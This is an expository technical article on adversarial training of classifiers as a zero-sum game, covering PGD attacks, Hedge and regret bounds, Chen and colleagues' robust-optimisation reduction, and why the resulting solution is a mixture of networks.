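# Online learning and game-theoretic methods for adversarial training of classifiers

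## What game is played when a classifier is trained against an adversary?

Adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs altered to raise its current loss, so that it still works when somebody tampers with its inputs. It is a form of robust optimisation, which chooses a solution by its worst-case loss over a stated set of possibilities. One can describe this training as a zero-sum game in which an adversary looks for alterations that raise the classifier's loss and the classifier adjusts to them. Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made in repeated rounds against data from an arbitrary source, supplies rules for playing this game and bounds on how badly those rules can do.

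A neural classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with many parameters $\theta$. Given an image, it returns a probability for each class, and a loss function measures how poorly those probabilities match the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes a small random batch of labelled images, computes how the average loss on the batch changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is not a convex function of the parameters, so this procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible network, though in practice it tends to find good ones.

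A network trained this way does well on images like those it was trained on, but it can do worse on others. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a character recogniser that encounters rotated characters and patterned backgrounds in photographs, and noisy pixelation in low-resolution images. These variations arise without any intent to harm, whereas an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier get it wrong.

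Small changes can do this because their effects add up. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift in the score is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If each weight has absolute value 0.01, changing every coordinate by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move the score by almost 1, although each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003.

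In both settings, the attacker changes inputs after training has finished. Corrupting the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem, and a defence against one does not necessarily help against the other.

### Two worst-case objectives

Suppose first that someone can write down the possible corruptions as a list of $m$ items. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the network's average loss on a copy of the data in which every image has undergone corruption $i$. Chen and colleagues' objective is then

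$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,m\}} L_i(\theta).$$

The attacker's only decision is which corruption to apply to the whole dataset. It cannot rotate one image and pixelate the next unless the list of corruptions includes that combination.

The objective behind most work on adversarial examples gives the attacker much more room. It attaches to every input a perturbation set, the altered versions that the attacker may use, such as all images within 8/255 of the original at every pixel. Writing $\Delta$ for the allowed changes and $(x_j, y_j)$ for the $n$ labelled images, the objective is

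$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),\,y_j\big).$$

The attacker knows the image, its label and the network, and picks the allowed change that most increases the loss on that image. Training minimises the average of these maximum losses, which is called the robust loss. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the worst allowed change to each one. The allowed changes normally include leaving the image as it is, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

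Even with the same set of corruptions, an attacker who chooses one for each image can cause more errors than an attacker who must apply one to the whole dataset. For example, if there are two images and two corruptions, and each corruption makes the classifier fail on a different image, the dataset-wide attacker causes an error rate of 50% and the per-image attacker causes 100%. With $m$ corruptions and $n$ images, the dataset-wide attacker has $m$ options and the per-image attacker has $m^n$ combinations, which include those $m$, so the per-image objective is always at least as demanding. If the attacker can instead change each pixel by any amount up to a limit, there are infinitely many options, so they cannot be listed.

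### Searching for the worst perturbation

To evaluate the per-input objective exactly, one would have to solve the inner maximisation for every image. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from a random point inside the perturbation set. Next it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the network fixed, and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Then it projects the result back into the set, which for a pixel-wise limit just means clipping any coordinate that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. The move and the projection repeat for a chosen number of rounds:

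$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the projection.

PGD uses the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were a linear function of the input, the most harmful change within a pixel-wise limit would push every coordinate to the limit in the direction of its gradient. One step would then solve the problem. A neural network's loss is approximately linear only over small changes to the input, so PGD takes many small steps. The loss may also have many local peaks, and PGD can stop at one that is far from the highest. Zhao adds that the gradients themselves may be uninformative, so that a network looks robust only because the search is making no progress. Using several random starts reduces the risk but does not remove it.

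So PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss but cannot overestimate it. Any harmful perturbation it finds is real, but one may still exist when it finds none. Proving that no allowed change alters the prediction requires other methods. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and the methods that produce one are often conservative, meaning they can fail to certify a network that is in fact robust.

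Standard adversarial training uses PGD on each batch to search for altered versions of the images that raise the network's loss, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters using those versions. Zhao credits this formulation to Madry and colleagues (2018).

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In both objectives, one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises. Each is therefore a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. A finite game of this kind can be written as a matrix $M$. One player chooses a row while the other simultaneously chooses a column, and the corresponding entry is the row player's loss. For the listed corruptions, the rows are networks, the columns are corruptions, and the entry for network $\theta$ and corruption $i$ is $L_i(\theta)$.

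A pure strategy is a single row or column, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or over columns. If the row player draws from a distribution $p$ and the column player from $q$, the row player's expected loss is $p^\top M q$. The adversary's mixed strategy assigns a probability to each corruption, and the classifier's is a distribution over networks, with a network drawn for each prediction.

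Matching pennies, an example used in *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), shows why mixing strategies matters. Each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins a penny if the sides match and loses one if they differ, so the row player's loss is −1 or +1. A best response is the option that does best against the opponent's present strategy. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the row player's best response is to always show heads, for an expected loss of −0.2. But if the opponent knows that the row player always shows heads, the opponent will show tails and win every round. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because one player can always do better by switching.

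If both players show heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. A player who uses these probabilities has an expected loss of 0 whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the probabilities in advance.

It might seem that moving second must be an advantage. With pure strategies it is: in matching pennies, a row player who commits first loses 1, and one who moves second gains 1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the advantage vanishes once players may mix:

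$$\min_p \max_q\, p^\top M q \;=\; \max_q \min_p\, p^\top M q .$$

This common number is called the value of the game. A row player who uses an equilibrium strategy has an expected loss of at most the value against every column. In the classifier's game, some distribution over networks therefore has an expected loss no greater than the value under each listed corruption. The theorem does not guarantee that any single network does as well. Orabona gives a more general version for continuous functions that are convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, over closed and bounded convex sets. A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem applies to distributions over networks but not to the parameters themselves.

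### Regret and the Hedge rule

Linear programming can find an equilibrium when the table is small and known. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, point out that the table may be unknown or far too large for this. A table with a row for every possible network is too large. They also note that the opponent may not be truly adversarial, in which case an equilibrium strategy gives up gains the player could have made. They propose playing the game repeatedly and learning from the results instead.

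In the repeated version, a player has $m$ options and in each round $t$ chooses a distribution $w_t$ over them. The loss $\ell_t(i)$ of every option then comes to light, including the options not taken, and the player suffers the weighted average. The player's regret after $T$ rounds is the total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)\;-\;\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

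An algorithm is no-regret if $R_T/T$ tends to zero whatever the opponent does. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, illustrate this goal with a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends at every race and wants to finish the season nearly as well off as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet.

A player who chooses a single option deterministically each round cannot achieve this against a hostile opponent. With two options, the opponent can assign a loss of 1 to the option the player is about to take and 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the player has lost $T$, while one of the two options has lost at most $T/2$. To avoid this, the player draws the option at random, and the opponent must fix the round's losses before the draw. As Orabona notes, the opponent may know the probabilities and use the outcomes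 of earlier draws, but it must not know the outcome of the current one.

Hedge, the rule in Freund and Schapire's 1995 paper, starts from equal weights and after each round multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks with that option's loss:

$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}}{\sum_{k} w_t(k)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(k)}},$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights react. The rule also goes by the names weighted majority, exponentially weighted average prediction and multiplicative weights, as *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) records. An adversary who wants the classifier's loss to be high uses the same rule with the sign reversed, so that a corruption's weight grows exponentially with the loss it has caused so far.

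If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln m}$. The argument follows the total unnormalised weight, $W=\sum_i e^{-\eta\cdot(\text{total loss of } i)}$, which starts at $m$. Freund and Schapire, adapting an earlier proof by Littlestone and Warmuth, bound it from both sides:

- The total is at least the weight of the best option alone, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that option's total loss is $L^*$.
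- Each round in which the player suffers a loss $a$ multiplies the total by at most $e^{-\eta a+\eta^2/2}$. If the player's total loss is $A$, the final weight is therefore at most $m\,e^{-\eta A+\eta^2T/2}$.

A player who keeps losing thus drives the total weight down, and the total cannot fall below what the best option still holds. Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms gives

$$A-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

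The first term comes from starting without knowing which option is best, and the second comes from reacting to each round's losses. The stated $\eta$ makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the bound. The logarithm comes from the exponential weighting, because the best option starts with only $1/m$ of the total weight, but repeated multiplication can make up the difference in a time proportional to $\ln m$.

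With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is about 0.07 per round. With 1,000 options, it is about 0.12. Having a hundred times as many options therefore less than doubles the bound, which makes long lists of corruptions practical. Halving the bound, however, takes four times as many rounds.

According to *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024), this regret is asymptotically optimal. The constant step size requires knowing $T$ in advance. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a variant whose step size shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln m/t}$, which achieves a bound of the same order at every $T$ simultaneously. The limit on the losses is more awkward for neural networks, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The bound applies only to a capped or rescaled version.

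### From low regret to equilibrium

Regret compares a player with its own best fixed option, and on its face has nothing to do with equilibrium. Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper made the connection explicit. Let two players meet for $T$ rounds, with $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ the averages of the strategies they used, and let their average regrets be $\epsilon_1$ for the minimiser and $\epsilon_2$ for the maximiser. The minimiser's average loss is at most $\min_p p^\top M\bar q+\epsilon_1$, by the definition of regret. Likewise the same average loss is at least $\max_q \bar p^\top M q-\epsilon_2$. Hence

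$$\max_q\,\bar p^\top M q\ \le\ \min_p\,p^\top M\bar q+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2 .$$

The left side is the minimiser's worst-case loss from playing $\bar p$. The right side, apart from the regrets, is at most the value of the game. So $\bar p$ is within $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ of the best possible guarantee for the minimiser, and the same holds for $\bar q$ for the maximiser. As the average regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

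Freund and Schapire ran this argument with one player using multiplicative weights and the other choosing the most damaging reply in each round. A player who replies after seeing the opponent's strategy adds no regret, so only one $\epsilon$ remains in the bound. Because $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the inequality also proves the minimax theorem. They credit Hannan, Blackwell, and Foster and Vohra with algorithms that have similar properties, and Fudenberg and Levine with independently proposing an equivalent algorithm. A later article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, stresses that the bounds hold for any opponent and any finite number of rounds. The asymmetric arrangement is the useful one for the classifier's game, because the adversary can run Hedge over the corruptions while the classifier replies through ordinary training on the reweighted data.

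In an adversarial bandit problem, a player learns only the reward of the option it took. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) cites the known result that, even with this limited feedback, when two algorithms for this problem play each other, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with high probability.

None of this applies to the strategies in use at the end of play. Orabona gives a simple two-variable game in which both players take gradient steps and their average positions converge to the equilibrium, but their current positions never do. The 2024 paper on Hedge-myopic systems reports periodic play when Hedge faces an opponent who considers only the immediate payoff, although the time-averaged strategy converges. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026), which counts adversarial training among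 the zero-sum games of machine learning, observes that algorithms for such games often fail to converge and may cycle or behave chaotically. In matching pennies, players who take turns switching to a best response cycle through the same four combinations of coins forever, even though each player shows heads exactly half the time. Repeatedly retraining a classifier against the latest attack can fail in the same way.

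## How can ordinary training produce a worst-case guarantee?

Cycling need not matter if the trainer keeps and uses every network from the run, because low regret makes the average of the strategies good even when the latest one is not. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to a list of $m$ corruptions. Their method is a reduction, which solves one problem by repeatedly calling a solver for another. The trainer wants a classifier with a low loss under the worst corruption, but the solver only has to find a network with a low weighted average of the losses, as ordinary training tries to do.

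This solver is the training oracle. Given weights $w(1),\dots,w(m)$ that sum to 1, it returns a network $\theta$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^m w(i)\,L_i(\theta)\ \le\ \alpha\,\min_{\theta'}\sum_{i=1}^m w(i)\,L_i(\theta').$$

The factor $\alpha$ is at least 1. If $\alpha=1$, the oracle always finds the best network for the weights. If $\alpha=1.2$, the weighted loss of its network may be up to 20% above the lowest possible. Ordinary training can serve as the oracle because the weights can be used as sampling probabilities. We corrupt each training image at random, choosing corruption $i$ with probability $w(i)$, and train as usual. Chen and colleagues called this solver a "Bayesian oracle" in the preprint and a "stochastic oracle" in the published version.

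Researchers use the same pattern for goals other than robustness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, set up a game between a randomised classifier and an opponent who assigns a penalty to each violated fairness constraint. Training then becomes a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some errors are weighted more heavily than others.

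### The algorithm

The inputs are the $m$ losses, each with values between 0 and 1, the oracle, a number of rounds $T$ and a step size $\eta$. Every corruption starts with a total of zero. In each round $t$, from 1 to $T$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It gives each corruption a weight proportional to the exponential of its total so far: $w_t(i)\propto\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}L_i(\theta_s)\big)$.
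2. It passes the weights $w_t$ to the oracle and stores the network $\theta_t$ that comes back.
3. It measures the loss of $\theta_t$ under every corruption and adds each result to that corruption's total.

The output is a randomised classifier that picks one of the $T$ stored networks for each prediction, each with probability $1/T$.

In the first round all the weights are equal, so the first network is the one that ordinary training on an even blend of the corruptions would produce. After that, weight moves towards the corruptions that have done the most damage. The adversary is only a set of weights that the training program updates, and it never has to sample a corruption, because the oracle takes the whole set of weights.

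Moving the weights gradually matters. Suppose there are two corruptions and three possible networks: two specialists with losses (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an all-rounder with losses (0.1, 0.1). If the adversary always put all its weight on the corruption with the highest total loss so far, an exact oracle would alternate between the specialists, because each has a loss of 0 on its own corruption and the all-rounder has 0.1. An even mixture of the specialists has an expected loss of 0.5 under both corruptions. Hedge starts with equal weights, which give each specialist a weighted loss of 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.1. The oracle returns the all-rounder, which adds the same loss to both totals, so the weights stay equal and the oracle returns the all-rounder in every later round.

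In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) describe the rule as a soft version of fictitious play, a procedure from the early 1950s in which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past moves. It is soft because the player favours the options that have done best so far without committing to one.

### Why the mixture's worst loss is low

Let $\theta^*$ be the best single network and $\tau$ its loss under its worst corruption, so that $\tau=\min_\theta\max_i L_i(\theta)$. Chen and colleagues' main theorem bounds the mixture's expected loss under every corruption $i$:

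$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(\theta_t)\ \le\ \alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

The proof follows the weighted loss in each round, $a_t=\sum_i w_t(i)L_i(\theta_t)$, which is the oracle's loss and the adversary's gain. For every round,

$$a_t\ \le\ \alpha\min_\theta\sum_i w_t(i)L_i(\theta)\ \le\ \alpha\sum_i w_t(i)L_i(\theta^*)\ \le\ \alpha\tau .$$

The first inequality is the oracle's guarantee. The next holds because the lowest weighted loss is at most the weighted loss of $\theta^*$. The last holds because a weighted average of the losses of $\theta^*$ is at most the largest of them, $\tau$. Averaging over the rounds gives $\frac1T\sum_t a_t\le\alpha\tau$.

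So far this shows only that the networks did well on the weightings they faced. They could still do badly on some corruption that carried little weight. The regret bound rules this out, because an adversary who had neglected a damaging corruption throughout would have high regret. Applied to the adversary's gains, it states that

$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(\theta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T a_t+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

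The left side is the mixture's worst expected loss. Replacing the average of the $a_t$ by its upper bound $\alpha\tau$ completes the proof.

The regret bound in the previous section is for losses, while the adversary here collects gains. The bound still applies if we treat $1-L_i$ as the adversary's loss, because the constant cancels in the regret. The oracle can also pick its network after seeing the weights, because Hedge's bound holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities.

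Chen and colleagues print a step size of $\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$, which is half the value that minimises the regret bound from the previous section. This makes the bound 25% larger than its minimum, and doubling the step size gives the theorem as stated.

Neither the number of possible networks nor the number of parameters appears in the bound. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the losses as functions of $\theta$, so they can be non-convex, and only the oracle has to deal with that difficulty. Freund and Schapire's 1996 argument had the same structure but used exact best responses. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, credit Krause and colleagues as well as Chen and colleagues with extending it to approximate ones.

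### A mixture can beat the best single network

The theorem compares the mixture with the best single network, but the proof also supports a stricter comparison with the best distribution over networks. Let $\tau^*$ be the value of the game, the lowest worst-case expected loss that any distribution over networks can achieve. It is at most $\tau$, because choosing a single network is the same as choosing a distribution that puts all its probability on that network.

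To get the stronger result, replace $\theta^*$ in the proof by a distribution $G$ that achieves $\tau^*$. For any weights, the best network has a weighted loss no higher than the average over networks drawn from $G$. That average is a weighted combination of $G$'s expected losses under the individual corruptions, none of which exceeds $\tau^*$. Hence $a_t\le\alpha\tau^*$, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged:

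$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(\theta_t)\ \le\ \alpha\tau^*+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove this in an appendix by treating each distribution over networks as one solution. An oracle for single networks also works for distributions, because the average weighted loss of several networks cannot be lower than that of the best one.

A small example with two corruptions and three models shows how much the two benchmarks can differ. Model A has losses (0.1, 0.9), B has (0.9, 0.1) and C has (0.6, 0.6). The best single model is C, with a worst-case loss of 0.6. Let $\eta=0.5$, and let the oracle be exact and return A whenever A and B tie.

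| Round | Weights | Weighted loss of A | of B | of C | Oracle returns | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.60 | B | 1.0, 1.0 |

After two rounds the totals are equal again, so round 3 repeats round 1 and the oracle keeps alternating between A and B. After any even number of rounds, the mixture is half A and half B, with an expected loss of 0.5 under each corruption. No mixture has a lower worst-case loss, because every model's average loss is at least 0.5 when the corruptions are weighted equally. Here $\tau=0.6$ and $\tau^*=0.5$.

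Training never produces C, the best single model. If the second corruption has weight $w$, A has a weighted loss of $0.1+0.8w$ and B has $0.9-0.8w$. These add up to 1, so one of them is always at most 0.5, and C's 0.6 is never the lowest. A and B each have a worst loss of 0.9, so searching the stored networks for a good single one would fail here. Chen and colleagues show that finding a single solution with a worst-case guarantee is NP-hard in general. Kawase and Sumita give a more extreme example with rewards, in which each choice on its own earns 0 on one of two objectives, while a fair coin toss between two choices earns an expected 1/2 on both.

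With an approximate oracle, the method may do no better than C alone. Under equal weights, C's weighted loss of 0.6 is 1.2 times the best available, so an oracle with $\alpha=1.2$ may return C in the first round. Because C's losses are equal, the weights do not change, and the oracle may return C in every later round. The mixture is then just C, and its worst loss of 0.6 equals $\alpha\tau^*$. A tighter proof therefore could not remove the factor $\alpha$ from the bound.

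### A faster bound when losses are small

The error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. When $\tau$ is small, a different regret bound gives a better result. In the version for Hedge that Arora and colleagues state for $\eta\le1$, the adversary's total regret is at most

$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i=1}^m w_t(i)L_i(\theta_t)^2+\frac{\ln m}{\eta}.$$

A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the first term is at most $\eta\sum_t a_t$. If the networks have low weighted losses, this term is small too. Adding it to the adversary's gain and using $a_t\le\alpha\tau$ as before gives

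$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(\theta_t)\ \le\ \alpha(1+\eta)\tau+\frac{\ln m}{\eta T}.$$

The main text of the preprint has $2\ln m$ in the last term, and its appendix has $\ln m$. The derivation supports $\ln m$, which Chen and colleagues also use in the published version.

For a fixed $\eta$, the last term falls in proportion to $1/T$, but the main term is multiplied by $1+\eta$. With four corruptions and $\eta=0.1$, 278 rounds guarantee a worst loss of at most $1.1\alpha\tau+0.05$. If $\tau$ were known, choosing $\eta$ to balance the two sources of error would give a total excess over $\alpha\tau$ of $2\sqrt{\alpha\tau\ln m/T}$, provided that this $\eta$ is at most 1. This excess is smaller than the original error term whenever $\alpha\tau$ is below one half. In practice $\tau$ is unknown, so the trainer has to guess when choosing $\eta$.

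Kawase and Sumita point out that a fixed additive error can be large relative to the value of the game. If $\tau=0.02$, a guarantee of 0.07 is three and a half times the optimum. With an exact oracle and four corruptions, guaranteeing a loss within 20% of $\tau$ takes about 173,000 rounds under the original bound and about 6,900 under the faster one. For reward-maximisation problems, they avoid the dependence on the game's value by running the procedure on capped objectives, so that one very large reward no longer determines the scale for the rest.

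### How many training runs the guarantee needs

Setting the error term equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives $T=2\ln m/\epsilon^2$. For four corruptions and an additive error of 0.05, this is $2\times1.386/0.0025$, or about 1,110 oracle calls, each of which trains a network. With 50 calls, the theorem guarantees only an error of about 0.24, which is weak for a loss between 0 and 1.

A tighter analysis reduces the number of oracle calls required. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) gives a sharper regret bound for rewards between 0 and 1, $\ln m/\eta+\eta T/8$. *From Many Models, One* (2025) records that with $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln m/T}$ the regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$. This is half the regret bound that Chen and colleagues use, and because the number of calls is inversely proportional to the square of the error, a quarter of the calls are enough. The algorithm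 is the same except that its step size is four times the one Chen and colleagues print. The table compares the bounds for an exact oracle.

| Bound | Calls for an error of 0.05, 4 corruptions | Calls for an error of 0.05, 1,000 corruptions | Error after 50 calls, 4 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$ | 1,110 | 5,527 | 0.24 |
| Sharper regret bound, $\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$ | 278 | 1,382 | 0.12 |
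| Faster bound with best $\eta$, if $\tau=0.1$ | 222 | 1,106 | 0.11 |

Going from 4 corruptions to 1,000 multiplies the number of calls by five, although each round also requires measuring the new network under every corruption.

All of these are worst-case figures. A particular run can do much better than the bound, because the oracle does not choose networks to increase the adversary's regret. In the example with models A, B and C, the mixture is optimal after two rounds.

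The trainer also has to store the networks, but a small linear program can reduce how many are needed. From the measured losses of all $T$ networks, it finds the probabilities that minimise the mixture's worst loss. Kawase and Sumita observe that such a program always has an optimal solution that uses no more options than there are objectives. With four corruptions, the final classifier therefore needs at most four networks, and its worst loss on the measured data is no higher than the uniform mixture's. The program runs after training, so it doesn't reduce the number of oracle calls.

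### What the guarantee assumes

Because the theorem relies on Hedge, it requires losses between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy can exceed 1. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the worst-case cross-entropy of every mixture was above 1.

Rescaling the losses can fix this, but it requires more oracle calls. The range matters only in the regret step, which involves the average losses of the networks that the oracle returns. If none of these averages exceeds some number $B$, the trainer can divide all losses by $B$ before updating the weights. The oracle's task stays the same, because dividing every loss by the same number changes neither the best network nor the factor $\alpha$. The error term in the original units becomes $B\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$, so the number of calls grows with $B^2$. For $B=4.6$, the cross-entropy of a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01,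 the 1,110 calls become about 23,500. Capping each image's loss at 1 would avoid this increase, but the oracle would then have to minimise the capped loss, whose gradient is zero on exactly the images that the network gets most badly wrong.

The assumption about $\alpha$ is harder to deal with. The definition requires one factor that holds under every possible weighting, but the proof uses only the $T$ weightings given to the oracle. If the oracle's factor in round $t$ is $\alpha_t$, the same argument gives a bound with the average of the $\alpha_t$ in place of $\alpha$. A few poor training runs therefore have a limited effect on the bound. Poor runs on weightings that Hedge produces repeatedly are more serious, because they raise the average.

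Nobody can measure $\alpha$ for a neural network, since that would require knowing the lowest weighted loss that any setting of the parameters achieves. A ratio is also an awkward measure when that minimum is close to zero. If the best network has a weighted loss of 0.001 and training finds one with 0.01, then $\alpha=10$, although the difference is only 0.009. Chen and colleagues note that their results extend to an oracle with an additive error. If each network's weighted loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum, the bound becomes $\tau^*+\delta+\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$. This bound describes the near-zero case better, although $\delta$ is just as hard to measure as $\alpha$.

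The trainer can still measure the mixture's worst loss on the training data, without any assumption about the oracle, by averaging the stored losses for each corruption and taking the largest. This doesn't show how much better another mixture could have done. With an exact oracle, the trainer could bound that too, because each $a_t$ would be the lowest possible weighted loss in its round and so could not exceed $\tau^*$. In the example with A, B and C, the average of the $a_t$ is about 0.46 and the mixture's worst loss is 0.5, so the value of the game must lie between them. When $\alpha$ is unknown, the lower limit is the average divided by $\alpha$, which is useful only if the trainer can bound $\alpha$.

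In the published reviews from NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer raised this issue, calling the main theorem a standard argument and objecting to the title's emphasis on non-convex objectives. The reviewer argued that the hard part of a non-convex problem is building the oracle, which the paper assumes exists. The objection is correct for neural networks, because Chen and colleagues write that they have no guarantees for network training and assume a factor $\alpha$ instead.

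Their other application does not need that assumption. The task is to choose a fixed number of people in a social network to start spreading a message, so that the message reaches many others under the least favourable of several possible networks. For any weighting of the networks, a greedy procedure that adds one person at a time provably achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reach. The reduction turns this into a worst-case guarantee with the same factor, apart from the error that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For neural networks, the reduction shows that good average-case training is enough for a mixture to perform well in the worst case, but it cannot prove that the training is good.

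## Why is the answer a mixture of networks, and can it be made into one?

A solution is proper if it belongs to the set the trainer searched, and improper otherwise. For neural networks, that set contains every network with a given architecture. The mixture that Hedge and the training oracle produce is improper because it draws one of $T$ networks at random for each prediction, which no single network of that architecture does. Keeping only one of the stored networks would give a proper solution, but it might be a poor one. In the earlier three-model example, each stored model had a worst loss of 0.9, while the mixture had a worst loss of 0.5.

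### Finding a good single solution is hard in general

Chen and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal single solution is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even with an exact training oracle and only polynomially many linear losses.

The proof starts from set packing, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a collection of sets $T_1,\dots,T_d$ whose members come from $m$ elements, the task is to find $k$ sets that share no element. It remains hard when $k<m/4$. Chen and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a robust optimisation problem with one loss per element. A solution consists of exactly $k$ items, and its loss is the sum of the losses of its items. There are two kinds of item:

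- Each set $T_r$ has one item. It adds $2/m$ to the loss of every element in $T_r$ and $1/(km)$ to the loss of every other element.
- Each element has $k$ decoy items. A decoy adds $1/k$ to the loss of its own element and nothing to the others.

The oracle's task is easy here. For any weights, it finds the element with the smallest weight, which is at most $1/m$, and returns that element's $k$ decoys. Each decoy adds at most $1/(km)$ to the weighted loss, and no other item adds less.

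Finding a good single solution is harder. If $k$ disjoint sets exist, choosing their items gives a worst-case loss of at most $2/m+(k-1)/(km)$, which is below $3/m$. Otherwise, every solution contains either a decoy, which alone causes a loss of $1/k>4/m$, or two overlapping sets, which cause a loss of at least $4/m$ on a shared element. A procedure that always came within $1/m$ of the best worst-case loss would therefore solve set packing. The printed theorem has $k/m$ instead of $1/m$, but the proof supports only $1/m$, the size of the gap between the two cases.

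One example has 12 elements, $k=2$ and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Choosing the first and third sets, which are disjoint, gives a worst loss of about 0.21, and any other choice gives at least 0.33. A mixture achieves a lower loss without finding disjoint sets. Picking one of the 12 elements at random and using its two decoys gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.08, under every loss function. No mixture can improve on this, because every item adds at least $1/(km)$ when the weights are equal.

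The theorem implies that no efficient procedure can take every problem that has an exact oracle and always return a near-optimal single solution, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. It does not show that training one network against four kinds of image corruption is hard, because the solutions in the proof are sets of items designed to encode a puzzle, and the difficulty appears only as the puzzles grow. The theorem also concerns a precision of $1/m$, which is 0.001 for a list of 1,000 losses, so a cruder approximation might still be feasible.

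Restricting the answer to one member of the original class can also increase the number of training examples needed, as *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) proves for lists of data distributions. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) gives a related result for attacks on individual inputs, but says only that improper learning, which allows answers outside the original class, "might" be necessary for neural networks.

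### Averaging the outputs keeps the guarantee

A mixture can be turned into a deterministic classifier, called an averaged ensemble, which runs all the stored networks on the image and averages the probabilities they assign to each class. Chen and colleagues show that this ensemble keeps the mixture's guarantee if the loss is convex in the prediction.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probabilities that network $t$ gives for image $x$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be their average. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so

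$$\ell\big(\bar p(x),y\big)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \ell\big(p_t(x),y\big).$$

Averaging both sides over all images under corruption $i$ gives the ensemble's loss on the left and the mixture's expected loss on the right. The ensemble's loss is therefore no higher than the mixture's under any corruption, so every bound on the mixture's worst loss also holds for the ensemble.

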